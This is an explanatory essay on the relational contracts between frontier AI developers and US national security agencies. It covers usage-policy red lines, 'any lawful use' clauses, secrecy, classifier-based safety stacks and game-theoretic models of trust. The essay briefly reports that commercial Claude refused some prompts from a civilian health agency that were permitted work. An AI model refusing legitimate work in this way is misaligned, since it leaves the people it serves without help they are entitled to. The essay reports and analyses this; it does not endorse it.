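# Relational contracts and trust between frontier AI developers and national security agencies

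## What do AI developers supply to national security agencies, and what is a relational contract?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since about 2024, several have supplied these models to military and intelligence agencies, above all the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025). Their agreements contain promises about safety and use that the parties cannot spell out in full and a court would struggle to enforce. A relational contract is an understanding that each side keeps because it values the future relationship, not because a court would enforce it. The idea is about sixty years older than the trade in military AI and began with ordinary manufacturers and their suppliers.

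### What the agencies buy

The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the US government's classified networks. American intelligence and defence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Poulson, who reports on the subject in a newsletter, writes that the company was working with the Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence by late 2023.

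In March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic reserves for national security users. Claude Gov differs from the commercial product partly in the software around the model. The commercial software looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes stop it, while Claude Gov's software can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Agencies want a separate version because commercial Claude can refuse their prompts. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to lift the refusals.

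On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic and three of its rivals, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out sequences of tasks with little step-by-step direction. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement, not a sum it has promised.

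The contracts look more like agreements for a joint research project than software licences. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet sued to obtain. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test datasets and brief them on missions and threats. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and what the next ones might do, and would send engineers and policy staff to simulated crises. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provided for its engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations.

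Military personnel use the models on separate systems for unclassified and classified work. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, in December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the Pentagon's own count, more than 1.3 million of its personnel used the portal in the first five months (cited in DW). xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026). The best-known system for classified work is Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analytics contractor Palantir. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Maven, generated proposed targets for the 2026 campaign in Iran.

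In March 2026 Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), although the company and the Pentagon had already fallen out over limits on its use. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight other companies, listed in a letter from US senator Warren (2026) to the defence secretary: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

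### The chain from developer to agency

Two other firms usually stand between the company that trains a model and the officer who uses it. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, supplies the secure computers that run the model. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds the model into the system that the agency's staff use. In late 2024, for example, Palantir offered Claude on a platform that Amazon hosted and the Pentagon had approved for secret data. The May 2026 list includes firms with different roles. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there at least partly as cloud providers, and Nvidia is best known for its chips.

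The supply chain limits what a developer can know. In the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations, without Anthropic's supervision, before a new Claude model goes into service. Anthropic's usage policy, a contractual list of prohibited uses, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The firms that ran the platforms agreed to that policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

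Those restrictions were therefore in one of several layered agreements. Tillipman points out that when a model reaches the field through an integrator, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern its use, with different rights and remedies from anything the developer has signed with the government. Developers also differ in how much control they keep. OpenAI has described a cloud-only deployment in which it keeps control of its safety stack (the technical controls, such as refusal training and classifiers, that a developer runs around its model). If that description is accurate, OpenAI can see and stop uses that Anthropic could not.

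### Ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements

Most US government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that supplies standard clauses and a settled procedure for disputes. It lets the government end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work, powers that no private customer has. A contractor that objects must usually comply and seek relief afterwards, typically money, under the Contract Disputes Act. Still, the rulebook often covers what the parties left out of the contract.

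An other transaction agreement is a flexible US defence agreement that lies outside those rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to it. The parties may copy the usual procedures into their text, but Tillipman explains that termination rights, dispute procedures and remedies exist only to the extent that the parties negotiated them. Anthropic's July 2025 award was a two-year prototype agreement of this kind. DefenseScoop reported that the $200 million agreement with OpenAI that the Pentagon announced in June 2025 was also of this kind, with completion due in July 2026. When OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks in February 2026, it did not name the legal form.

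A prototype agreement leaves much to goodwill because few default rules apply and its term is short. Much of its value to a developer lies in what may come after it, and The Intercept found that the 2025 prototypes later formed the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Most of the evidence on these partnerships is American because most of the published agreements are. Even the American record has large gaps. The government redacted long passages of what it gave The Intercept, and Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the May contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". Other governments also buy AI, as Poulson's Australian example indicates, but their terms have rarely become public.

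### Promises that no court will enforce

Suppose a restaurant buys fish every morning from the same merchant, who has promised the chef the best of the catch. Their agreement is an incomplete contract because it does not cover every situation that may arise, such as a storm keeping the boats in harbour or a hotel offering double for the turbot. If the merchant sells the good turbot to the hotel and sends the chef a poor one, the chef can tell at once but could not prove to a court, months later, how fresh the fish was. The breach is therefore observable but not verifiable. Their agreement is also a relational contract, which the merchant keeps on most mornings because years of the chef's custom are worth more to him than one day's premium from the hotel.

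A relational contract can be precise and written down. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) divides every contract into an external part, which instructs a court or other outside enforcer, and an internal part, which records how the parties have agreed to act. The internal part may be long, detailed and in writing, but a court can't enforce it because the court lacks the information to apply it. A signed agreement of several hundred pages between a developer and the Pentagon can therefore be a relational contract in the clauses that matter most for safety.

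Breaches are harder to detect in the military case than in the chef's. The chef sees the bad fish, but a developer that cannot read an agency's prompts may never learn that the agency has crossed a red line, meaning a use that the developer says it will not permit. A threat to end the relationship does little against a breach that nobody outside the agency notices.

### From Wisconsin factories to economic theory

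The classic evidence that business runs on such understandings is *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963). Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms about when they used contracts and when they did not. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Macaulay used "contract" to mean both careful planning for whatever might go wrong and the possibility of legal sanctions if it did.

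Firms described the goods and the price carefully, but they planned much less for mishaps, and least of all for whether a court would enforce the deal. Buyer and seller would each send a printed form with its own terms on the back, the two sets of terms would conflict, and clerks would file both unread. One large packaging manufacturer audited its orders for sample days in four years. It carried on trading even though it had failed to agree on terms, or to form a binding contract at all, in 75 per cent of the sampled orders from 1953 and 59.5 per cent of those from 1956, the best of the four years.

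Businesses also tended to settle disputes informally. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel and pay at most for the seller's major expenses, although the law would also have made them liable for the seller's lost profit. One said, "If something comes up, you get the other man on the telephone." Macaulay asked 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers about litigation, and none had taken part in a contract case that went through trial.

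Macaulay argued that businesses had substitutes for contract law. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years. Engineers on the two sides solved problems together, and a grateful buyer's engineers might write the next specification so that only that seller could meet it. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and news of a bad supplier spread. Insisting on every clause looked like distrust and invited the other side to do no more than the contract required.

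The study has limits, some of which Macaulay stated. The sample leaned towards machinery makers, and bias was likely. The conditions that he thought made informality safe matter more for military AI. The products were mostly standard, experienced people wrote the specifications, and buyers could test whether they had received what they ordered. Macaulay found that firms planned in detail and wanted enforceable terms when performance was complex and took a long time, or when a default could do great harm. Both apply to a frontier model in a targeting system. By Macaulay's reasoning, the Pentagon and its suppliers should rely on formal contracts more than a Wisconsin factory did. If they rely on the relationship instead, convenience is probably not the only reason.

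Watson traces the term "relational contract" to legal scholarship and names Macaulay and the law professor Ian Macneil as its main references. Macneil, writing mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, placed contracts on a range from one-off sales between strangers to long associations such as employment. In longer associations, the parties settle much of their bargain as they go along, and an outsider can learn less from the original document about what they owe each other. Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, describes Macaulay's 1963 article as the foundation of modern work on the subject by economists and management scholars.

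Macaulay had found that habit, friendship, conscience and self-interest all helped people keep their agreements. Economists asked whether self-interest alone would be enough. Game theorists had worked out the core of an answer in the late 1950s by studying what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. According to Watson, Lester Telser applied it to repeat purchases around 1980, as did Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler. A price above the competitive level gives a seller something to lose, and so a reason to keep quality high when the buyer cannot check it in advance. In 1989 Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson built a model of employment that separated what the parties can observe from what they can prove, a distinction central to the chef's case.

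### Two meanings of trust

In this work and in disputes over military AI, people use "trust" for two different beliefs. One is that the other party is honest and would keep its word even against its own interest. The other is that keeping its word is in its interest. Macaulay's interviews contain both. Businessmen who said "We can trust old Max" were vouching for a man's character, while a buyer who counted on a seller's hope of repeat orders was judging the seller's interest. The lawyer who reported the remark was sick of hearing it, because the trouble was usually that the two sides had failed to reach an agreement both understood, not that someone was dishonest.

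The government's case against Anthropic came to depend on the first meaning of trust. By the summer of 2026, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". As evidence, it cited the company's hostile manner in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Hostility may be evidence of a supplier's character, but it is weak evidence of what the supplier would gain or lose from sabotage.

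OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was counting on the Pentagon's self-interest when he told staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That reasoning holds only while OpenAI's models are better than the alternatives. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. Trust in character has a different weakness, because it is trust in particular people, and the officials who negotiate an agreement may leave before it ends.

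## Why can the safety terms not be fully written down?

If a developer could write down every use it objected to and prove every breach, it would not have to rely on the Pentagon's character or interests. The public agreements fall far short of that. Some of the gaps are due to haste, but there are four deeper causes: nobody can list the future uses of a general-purpose model, key words have no agreed definition, the agency interprets the law that the agreements refer to, and secrecy hides breaches from the developer.

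### Anthropic's two prohibitions and the January memo

The public knows Anthropic's terms mainly through its lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As the court describes them, both prohibitions apply whether or not the law allows the use. Anthropic did not want to tie the surveillance prohibition to existing law because it believed that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that the law was not written to address. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

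On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memo that left no room for such terms. It required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. Such a clause lets the agency use the model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits set by the supplier. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering the technical guardrails that suppliers build as well as their contract terms. The memo's stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

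Hegseth's second reason was authority. In February he told Anthropic's leaders that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he would not give up the two prohibitions.

By early May Hegseth had most of what the memo demanded. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to those Google had just signed, and that only Anthropic had refused. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour left the memo in place. The ruling dealt with the penalties the government had imposed on the company, and the court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

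In practice, an "any lawful use" clause still leaves the parties to work out which uses are "lawful", even though it appears to make the contract complete by classifying every conceivable use as permitted or forbidden.

### OpenAI's text of 28 February and its additions of 2 March

The fullest public wording of the terms is in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as that use is consistent with the law, the Pentagon's operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Narrower terms cover weapons and surveillance.

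The contract's sentence on weapons bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI's own red line, stated on the same page, is much broader and rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, for its testing requirements, but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

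For intelligence work, the February text requires any handling of private information to comply with a list of authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The text also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The last five words make it unclear whether the sentence bans anything that the listed authorities allow.

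OpenAI's staff and customers objected, and the company announced additions on 2 March. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

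OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published extracts give little support for this. Only the weapons directive has a date that could fix a version, 25 January 2023. The statutes are cited with their years of enactment, but these are part of their names. Tillipman notes that without the full agreement, outsiders cannot tell how the contract is supposed to keep later changes from applying.

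### What is known of Google's agreement

Google agreed to terms for classified work in late April 2026. A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The rest of the known wording comes from a report in The Information, which other outlets repeat consistently.

According to Tom's Hardware, the contract states that the system should not support domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" for a duty, and "should not" reads more like a shared hope. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight may apply only to the weapons, or it may apply to mass surveillance too and so permit it when somebody oversees it.

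Two further terms weaken the restriction. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. It must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Based on the reported wording, this fairly describes the surveillance term.

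### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, tried to write similar terms for its contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), gave the government a licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read this as covering filters and guardrails that operate while the model is answering. But the draft added that suppliers need not retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. A refusal learned in training would therefore have broken the rule, but the supplier would have had no duty to remove it.

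After industry protested, GSA removed both terms from its revised draft of 17 June, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The licence in that draft covered only the purposes and work defined in each contract or order. GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking, and made it mandatory from 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, lists the final changes and does not mention either term returning.

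The government kept the power to suspend use of a model at any time. The clause also overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Some vague wording also remained. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that alarms the clause's critics. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

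Civilian and military buyers have since taken different approaches. On 27 October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, the one developer that had refused the Pentagon's clause, and offered agencies a 40 per cent discount on usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### Uses that nobody can list

It is harder for a contract to specify the uses of a language model than those of a lorry, because the same model may check invoices and sift intercepted messages, and its users keep finding new work for it. OpenAI's February contract text did not mention commercially bought personal data, even though agencies were already analysing such data, and the company had to add it within three days. Altman conceded at the time that the technology was not ready for many uses and that OpenAI did not yet fully understand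 the safeguards they would need, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

The models change as well as their uses. Developers often replace a model with a more capable one within months, and a limit drafted around the old model's weaknesses may make little sense for the new one. GSA uses a procedure instead of a list, requiring suppliers to tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output less truthful.

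Macaulay's businessmen also dealt with unforeseen problems by telephoning each other. Anthropic may have proposed something similar. Emil Michael of the Pentagon stated in the lawsuit that Anthropic's leaders had told Pentagon officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael had earlier described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Even on the account most favorable to Anthropic, calling a supplier is a poor way to fill a gap in a contract when an officer has minutes to decide, and an agency can reasonably refuse to depend on it.

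### Undefined words and the power to interpret them

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, showed how much the March additions leave open by playing what he called an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reprints the exercise. Carson argued that "surveillance" under FISA means acquiring the contents of communications with a device, so analysing location records that the government has lawfully bought would then not count as surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest ongoing activity, so a single search of a database might be neither. The phrase "the Department understands" could also be weaker than a plain prohibition. Speaking for himself, Carson thought that the additions, if the Pentagon applied them in good faith, improved on current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse Americans through commercial databases.

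The word "intentionally" causes a separate problem. Tillipman asks whether the ban applies only when someone sets out to monitor Americans, or also when a broader task incidentally turns up information about particular Americans. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a risk that a ban on intentional surveillance does not address.

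Better drafting could help. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or setting a procedure for handling them when they appear. But the January memo limits what any definition can achieve. A definition wider than the law would rule out a lawful use, which the memo forbids, and one that matches the law would add nothing to what already binds the government. The March ban on using bought data is valuable only where it goes beyond the law, and the Pentagon can comfortably accept it only while its meaning stays vague. So the vagueness is probably not just an accident of negotiating for two days.

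The Pentagon's negotiators also liked qualifiers that left the decision to them. According to thezvi, in talks with Anthropic they offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw this as a loophole, since the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate.

Who interprets the contract matters more than its exact words. When an agency uses the AI, it is the first to interpret the terms and often the only one. Anthropic sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. Both companies may agree with the Pentagon today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but Tillipman points out that this agreement lasts only until the government changes its reading.

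There is a reasonable case for still leaving the agency to interpret the law. Suppliers have no special competence in constitutional law, and five suppliers might give a commander five different readings of it. The usual check on an agency's reading is a court or a legislature, but both find it hard to act on a use they don't know about.

### Secrecy

Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, whereas Macaulay's buyers could inspect the goods they received. Data protection rules limit what suppliers can see in unclassified work too. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, which meant that suppliers' staff could review government data only where strictly necessary and had to record each review in a log the government could see. Limits on human access remained in June, as Pullin and colleagues note. The final clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists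 because the government used the model and that shows how the government works or hints at its non-public activities. A supplier that searched an agency's prompts for signs of misuse would be handling this kind of information.

The agencies have good reason to keep secret what their analysts ask a model, since a record of it would be valuable to a foreign spy. But the developer needs the same record to check whether the agency has kept its word. Making a breach observable is therefore riskiest where a breach would matter most.

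### One request under three agreements

Suppose the Pentagon buys a file of phone locations from a data broker. An analyst at a military headquarters asks a model to group the phones by their most frequent locations. The analyst is looking for foreign agents, but several thousand of the phones belong to Americans.

The request may well breach Anthropic's policy. Nobody has published a definition of "mass surveillance", but analysing thousands of people's movements could plausibly qualify, whatever the analyst's aim. Anthropic and the Pentagon both seem to have read the term that way. thezvi, who drew on public and private sources, reports that the Pentagon insisted to the end on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party data on Americans, and that this was one reason the talks failed.

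The analyst's work probably doesn't breach OpenAI's February text, provided that the purchase was lawful and the work has a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It does seem to breach the March additions, which mention bought data, but the Pentagon could reply that the Americans are in the file by accident, that their phones appear as numbers without names, and that one sorting job is not tracking. Those replies would be much weaker if the analyst then asked where one particular American slept every night last month. The answer also depends on which agency employs the analyst, since the NSA would need a new agreement to use the model at all.

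Google's reported terms make it easiest for the Pentagon to argue that it complied. They state only what "should not" happen, and having an analyst read the results might count as appropriate human oversight.

The agreements differ more sharply on what happens after the request.

| Agreement | Would the supplier know? | Who decides whether it is a breach? | What could the supplier do? |
|---|---|---|---|
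| Anthropic's usage policy | No, unless someone tells it | Anthropic claims the right, but rarely has the facts | Complain to the integrator or stop supplying; it cannot switch off a deployed model |
| OpenAI's text with the March additions | Perhaps, if its classifiers flag the request | The Pentagon first; OpenAI through what its safety stack blocks | Block the request, if the contract allows that, or terminate |
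| Google's reported terms | Not publicly known | The Pentagon | Object, without a veto |

OpenAI names termination as the remedy for a violation, but termination is clumsy. Tillipman explains that it withdraws the whole technology and comes after the analyst has finished. It may also be unavailable. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran campaign, the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

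Trope concludes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that, under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier that stops work during a dispute would probably be in material breach itself. Stopping would also damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding the next contract.

### How far can software replace wording?

In response, OpenAI points to its cloud-only safety stack, over which it claims "full discretion", and to engineers with security clearances. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

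Anthropic had nothing comparable on the Pentagon's systems, although some commentators believed it did. In March thezvi wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests outright, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. In August the court found otherwise, and its finding is better evidence. Although the finding draws on Anthropic's own statements, and the company had a motive to play down its control because the government was accusing it of keeping a back door into military systems, the government produced no evidence of such control despite having every reason to do so.

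OpenAI is right that a safety stack could stop a request before the harm is done, which a usage policy cannot do. Tillipman thinks it may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. It is more doubtful that the stack amounts to verification. In the location case, a classifier would receive phone numbers or device codes, places and times, but probably not where the file came from, which phones belong to Americans or why the analyst wants them sorted. Those missing facts decide whether there is a breach. An analyst could also divide the work into steps that each look harmless. Somebody at OpenAI must also decide what the classifier should catch, which means settling privately what "surveillance" and "intentionally" mean. And a cleared engineer who found a breach could not lawfully describe it to the public or to colleagues without clearance.

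OpenAI relies on a cloud-only agreement to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons would need a model on the device itself. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks this offers little protection because the model would be running in the cloud anyway. Which view is right depends on how such weapons will be built. A drone that must keep working when its radio link is jammed needs a model on board, but a system that picks targets from a distant data centre and passes them to drones does not.

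The largest uncertainty is legal. Tillipman asks whether the safety stack or the "any lawful use" clause prevails when the stack blocks a use that the law permits. OpenAI could argue that its stack is one of the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" mentioned in the contract, and the Pentagon could reply that the phrase means its own protocols. The published extracts include no clause that grants OpenAI the discretion it claims. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the danger that a supplier would disable a model during an operation, but a stack that can block requests brings back some of that danger.

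Google's reported terms settle the question in the government's favor, since the company must help adjust its filters when asked. The January memo suggests the same for everyone else. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". If OpenAI's stack ever refuses a lawful order, the outcome will probably depend less on the contract than on whether the Pentagon would rather accept the refusal or do without the model.

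## When does a promise hold without a court?

Choosing between accepting a refusal and doing without the model means comparing payoffs. Economists typically analyse such a choice as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again, so what one party does now affects how the other treats it later.

### A single deal

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to supply a model to an agency, on the understanding that the agency will respect a limit that no court would enforce. If the developer refuses, both get 0. If it supplies the model and the agency respects the limit, the agency gets 4 and the developer gets 2. If the agency breaks the limit, it gets 7 and the developer loses 2, perhaps because staff resign over the breach. The units stand for whatever the two sides care about, including money, military advantage and reputation.

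Economists call this a trust game. If it is played only once, the developer refuses to supply the model. It expects the agency to break the limit once it has the model, because breaking it gives the agency 7 and keeping to it gives only 4. The developer would then lose 2, so it prefers to refuse and get 0. Both end up with nothing, although the agency could have had 4 and the developer 2. A promise from the agency doesn't help, because the developer knows the agency will still gain more by breaking it.

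The developer can also break its promise. It might reveal something it learned in confidence, or withdraw its engineers when the agency needs them. Suppose it gets 3 in the period when it does this, instead of the 2 it would get by keeping its promise.

### The same deal every year

Now suppose the two sides meet every period, with no fixed end. Each cooperates as long as the other does, and after a breach the injured side never relies on the other's word again. Game theorists call this kind of response a trigger strategy, and Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) assume it in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*.

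A payoff next period is worth less than the same payoff now. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much less. A payoff of 4 is worth 4d today if it comes next period and 4d² if it comes the period after.

Call a party's payoff from cooperating c, its payoff in the period when it breaks the understanding b, and its fallback f. The fallback is what it gets in each later period if the relationship ends. A party that keeps its word gets c now and c in every later period, which adds up to c + dc/(1 − d). A party that breaks its word gets b now and f in every later period, or b + df/(1 − d). Keeping the understanding is at least as good as breaking it when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Moving the present to one side and the future to the other gives:

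b − c ≤ d/(1 − d) × (c − f)

The left side is the temptation, which is what the party gains immediately by breaking the understanding instead of keeping it. The right side is what it loses later. Bonatti (2015) states the same condition in MIT teaching slides: the value of the relationship after cooperation, minus its value after cheating, must exceed the gain from cheating.

The agency would gain 7 − 4 = 3 by breaking its promise, but would lose 4 in every later period if the relationship ended. It therefore keeps its promise if 3 ≤ 4d/(1 − d), so d must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. The developer would gain 3 − 2 = 1 by breaking its promise and lose 2 in every later period, so it needs a d of at least 1/3.

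Both thresholds look easy to meet. If a period is a year, an interest rate of about 5 per cent implies a d of roughly 0.95. The multiplier d/(1 − d) is then 19, and the agency's future with the developer is worth 76, compared with a temptation of 3. Almost any promise would hold on those figures, which is a reason to doubt them.

### New leaders and a shorter future

A relationship can end without anyone breaking a promise. Baker and colleagues give the usual interpretation of an endlessly repeated game, in which the parties need not live forever but may "die together at a random date". This interpretation leaves out that an understanding with a government can end while both parties survive, because the next leaders may not feel bound by it.

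Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each period that new leaders will discard the understanding. It then lasts a little over three periods on average. The agency receives a future payoff only if the understanding survives until then, so the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, equivalent to an interest rate of about 50 per cent. The multiplier falls from 19 to just under 2. The agency's future payoffs are now worth about 7.9 instead of 76, and the developer's are worth about 4.

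If the future relationship is worth 7.9 to the agency, it still outweighs the ordinary temptation of 3, and the promise holds. But in a war, the forbidden use may be worth much more. If breaking the limit brings the agency 12 instead of 7, its temptation rises to 8, and the promise fails because 8 is more than 7.9.

It fails only just, and a slightly different turnover rate would save it. The table gives the agency's position at several rates.

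| Chance each period that the understanding is discarded | Effective discount factor | Value of the agency's future | Covers a calm-time temptation of 3? | Covers a wartime temptation of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 76 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 0.855 | 23.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 0.665 | 7.9 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 0.475 | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 0.38 | 2.5 | No | No |

Nobody has measured how often AI agreements break down. A change of policy under the same leaders shortens the relationship the parties can expect, just as a change of leaders after an election does. Hegseth led the Pentagon both when it made its award to Anthropic in July 2025 and when he issued the January memo that ruled out Anthropic's terms.

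Turnover also weakens milder punishments. A developer may be unwilling to end a large contract over one breach and prefer to suspend cooperation for a period. With a d of 0.95, the agency loses 3.8 from a one-period suspension, which is enough to outweigh a temptation of 3. With a d of 0.665, it loses only about 2.7, which is not enough. The developer would then have to suspend cooperation for at least two periods, and the agency would have to believe that it would.

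If the full promise would not hold in a war, the parties may do better to agree on a smaller one. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that when the future relationship is worth too little to sustain the best level of quality, a buyer and supplier should settle for the highest level it can sustain. The same reasoning applies to an agency's restraint. With a wartime exception, the agency might gain only 6 by breaking what remained of the limit, less than the 7.9 that the future relationship is worth to it. If the developer insisted on the whole limit, the agency might abandon all of it in a war. A smaller promise helps only if the developer can accept the exception. If the developer considers the excepted use intolerable, the relationship may be unable to protect the limit in a war.

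### Breaches that the developer may not see

So far we have assumed that the developer notices every breach. In Malcomson's model, the buyer can check the supplier's work only some of the time, which effectively divides the supplier's temptation by the probability of detection. A supplier that expects the buyer to catch one lapse in four behaves as though its temptation were four times as large.

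The same arithmetic applies when a developer has to check on an agency. If the developer discovers only a quarter of breaches, the agency's calm-time temptation rises from 3 to 12, which exceeds the 7.9 its future is worth. The developer would have to discover about 38 per cent of breaches for the promise to hold even in calm times. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it probably could not count on discovering nearly that many.

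Installing a model on a classified network therefore affects the promise in two opposing ways. Once staff have built their work around the model, replacing it is slow and costly, so the agency loses more if the relationship ends. But the developer also sees less of what the agency does. Malcomson shows that an investment tailored to one partner can make an understanding harder to sustain if it makes monitoring harder. In the invented example, suppose the move to a classified network lowers the agency's fallback from 0 to −1, which raises the value of its future from 7.9 to about 9.9, but also cuts the chance of detection from a half to a quarter. The adjusted temptation then doubles from 6 to 12, which is more than the agency's future is worth, so the promise no longer holds.

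### Who controls the model

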